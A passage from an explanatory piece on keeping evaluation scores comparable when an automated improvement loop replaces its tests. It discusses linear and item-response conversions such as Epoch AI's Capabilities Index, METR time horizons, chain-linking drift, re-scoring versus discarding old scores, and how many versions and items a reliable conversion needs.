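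Both methods depend on assumptions that a loop can easily break:

- The tests must measure the same ability. Two programs may both score 50 on reading amounts, but only one of them may be able to flag fraud, so no formula could predict both of their scores on a test that includes fraud.
- The relationship must be a straight line over the range that matters. In the example, an old score of 90 would become 105.
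- The same line must suit every system. A switch to another language model could help with photographed invoices and make no difference to typed ones.
- The old test must not have selected the systems that provide the link.

Exam boards can mostly assume that last condition holds, but promoted versions were chosen because they scored well on the old items, partly through luck and overfitting. They lose some of that advantage on fresh items, so the new test looks harder than it is and the converted bar comes out too low. Using a random sample of all past candidates, including rejected ones, reduces the problem. The same problem affects common items. If four points of the current version's ten-point lead came from overfitting to the 50 old invoices, the retired version would have scored 58%, so the estimate of 55% is three points too low.

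METR's seven models allow a rough check of the linear formula. When fitted to the logarithms of the other six models' horizons, the formula predicts a new horizon of about nine hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured five hours and 20 minutes, with an interval from just under three hours to about 12, so the prediction is not clearly wrong. But Opus 4.5 was stronger than the other six models, and a promotion bar is often similarly above most of the versions that could help to convert it.

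### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies the idea of common test-takers to dozens of tests at once. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that models tested on several benchmarks show how hard those benchmarks are relative to one another. If one model has been tested on benchmarks A and B, and another on B and C, the index can place A and C on the same scale even though no model has been tested on both.

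The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but α is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72% on the first and 59% on the second, so an owner could translate a bar of 72% on ARC-AGI into 59% on WeirdML. Unlike a straight line, this curve never gives a score above 100%.

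Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. The Bayesian model estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives a range of plausible values for each. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other AI model's range is relative to those two. An AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near either end are poor at distinguishing models.

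Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes a correction for faulty tests. It treats 60% as full marks on the first version of FrontierMath's Tier 4, because 40% of the problems had errors. This would raise GPT-5.5's old score from about 35% to 58%, well below the roughly 72.5% it got on version 2. Adjusting an old score for the test's error rate is therefore only a partial substitute for re-running the model on a corrected test.

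The index depends on overlap between sets of results. The notes titled *Epoch AI* describe an internal version at Anthropic that adds hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Few results connect these benchmarks to the public data, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Because the index fits all results jointly, adding a benchmark can also change the score of a model that nobody has retested.

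A single scale also assumes that systems differ mainly in one general ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI but close to chance on hard science questions, while many models do the opposite. One number per test-taker can't rank people above those models on one test and below them on the other, so the project uses four. An invoice program that gets better at layouts and worse at currencies would pose the same problem.

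Even a scale that gets the order right may have uneven units, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues about benchmark scores in general. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks in METR's data that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This is a reason for a promotion rule to rely more on converted rankings than on converted margins.

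### Chain-linking and drift

A price index follows the cost of a basket of goods, which statisticians update as people's spending changes. To keep the index continuous, they price the old and new baskets in the same period, then multiply the old basket's price change up to that period by the new basket's change after it. If the old basket rose by 10% and the new one by 5%, the linked index is up 15.5% (1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155). A loop can do much the same by scoring one version on both tests, then adding the gains on the old test up to that version to the gains on the new test after it.

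Each link needs only one overlap, but small errors can build up, which statisticians call chain drift. Suppose that tea and coffee both cost $1 and that shoppers always spend half their money on each. Coffee goes on sale at half price for a month, so the index falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. When coffee returns to $1, its price doubles, and the next link is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The linked index is now 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, a rise of 12.5%, although both prices are back where they started. After five such sales, the index would be up 80%.

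In a loop, overfitting can cause similar drift. Suppose the score rises five points in every epoch, but one of those points comes from chance features of that epoch's items. The incumbent loses that point on fresh items. The link adds it back, as if the loss came from a harder test. After ten epochs, the linked record shows 50 points of progress when the true gain is 40. Random errors do less damage because they partly cancel. Ten links with a standard error of one point each give a total standard error of about three points.

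If the original program still runs, the owner can check for drift by scoring it and the current version on the latest test. This measures the whole gain directly, and a large difference from the linked figure suggests drift.

### Convert, re-score or discard

Conversion takes little computation once the company has scored a few versions on both tests. It suits a replacement set of the same kind, such as 200 new invoices from the same stream of post. But a converted score is only an estimate, and it is least reliable outside the range of the retained versions' scores. Conversion fails if the new test measures something different from the old one.

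Re-scoring gives the most direct comparison. When only the answer key or the scoring script has changed, the company can mark its saved answers again, as it did after finding the misplaced decimal points. New items require new runs. Evaluating one model typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so repeating all 33 evaluations one after another would take eight months or more.

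Some old versions can no longer run. An invoice program that relies on a hosted language model stops working when the provider withdraws that model, even if the company has kept all its own code. Before two models went out of service, METR tested them on the new tasks under the old software. An owner who hears that a model will soon be withdrawn could likewise use a draft of the next test to score the versions that depend on it.

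Re-scoring can also be unfair to old versions. If the company adds a fraud detection requirement, versions built before it will score badly. Those scores are correct under the new requirement, but they aren't evidence that the earlier work was poor.

The simplest policy is to discard the old scores, as the Red Queen system does with scores that depended on a replaced evaluator. Only the incumbent needs a new score before promotions can resume. But the loop then loses its record of long-term progress, and nobody may notice if the program slowly gets worse at something that recent tests no longer cover. Someone also has to reset any absolute bar, probably already knowing how the incumbent does on the new test.

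Old scores can stay on record after the loop stops using them for decisions. METR displays versions 1.0 and 1.1 side by side and keeps a dated list of updates, so readers can at least see where one series ends and the next begins.

### How many versions and items a conversion needs

The error in a converted bar depends on how many versions the owner has retained, how many items each test has and how far the bar is from those versions' average score. Suppose that two equally good versions disagree on a share d of items. With m items in each test and a conversion slope of b, the versions will scatter around the line by about

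s = 100 × √( d(1 + b²) / 2m )

points. With n retained versions, the standard error of the converted bar is then roughly

s × √( 1/n + z²/(n − 1) )

where z is the distance between the old bar and the versions' average old score, in standard deviations.

In the worked example, b is 1.5 and z is 0.6. If d is 10% and each test has 200 items, s is about 2.9 points and three versions give a standard error of about two points. The new bar is estimated at 54 but could easily be anywhere from 50 to 58. The three versions in the example lie exactly on a line, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

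The next table shows how many retained versions would bring the standard error down to one point:

| Items in each test | Old bar of 56 (z = 0.6) | Old bar of 70 (z = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 | 42 |
| 500 | 5 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 9 |

These are minimums. Successive versions of one program often differ by a single edit, and 12 near-copies provide less information than 12 independent systems.

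Common items are a poor substitute on a small test. If k of the new test's m items are old ones, and the retired and current versions disagree on a share D of items, the standard error of the retired version's estimated score is about

100 × √( D × (1/k − 1/m) )

With D at 20% and 50 of 200 items in common, that is 5.5 points. Reducing it to one point would take 182 common items, leaving only 18 new ones, too few to replace a worn-out test. With 2,000 items, 1,000 common ones would be enough, provided the loop had not overfitted to them.

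The invoice company's rule requires a lead of five invoices, or 2.5 points. A converted score with a standard error of one point can be off by two points, which is most of that lead. The company should therefore score the incumbent directly on the new test whenever it can, and use conversion for the historical record.

These formulas take the disagreement rates as given, and real loops may not fit a straight line. An owner can check the fit by leaving out one retained version at a time, predicting its new score from the others and comparing the prediction with the actual score. The strongest versions matter most because they are closest to the bar. If the predictions for them are off by more than the required lead, the owner should set a new bar instead of converting the old one.
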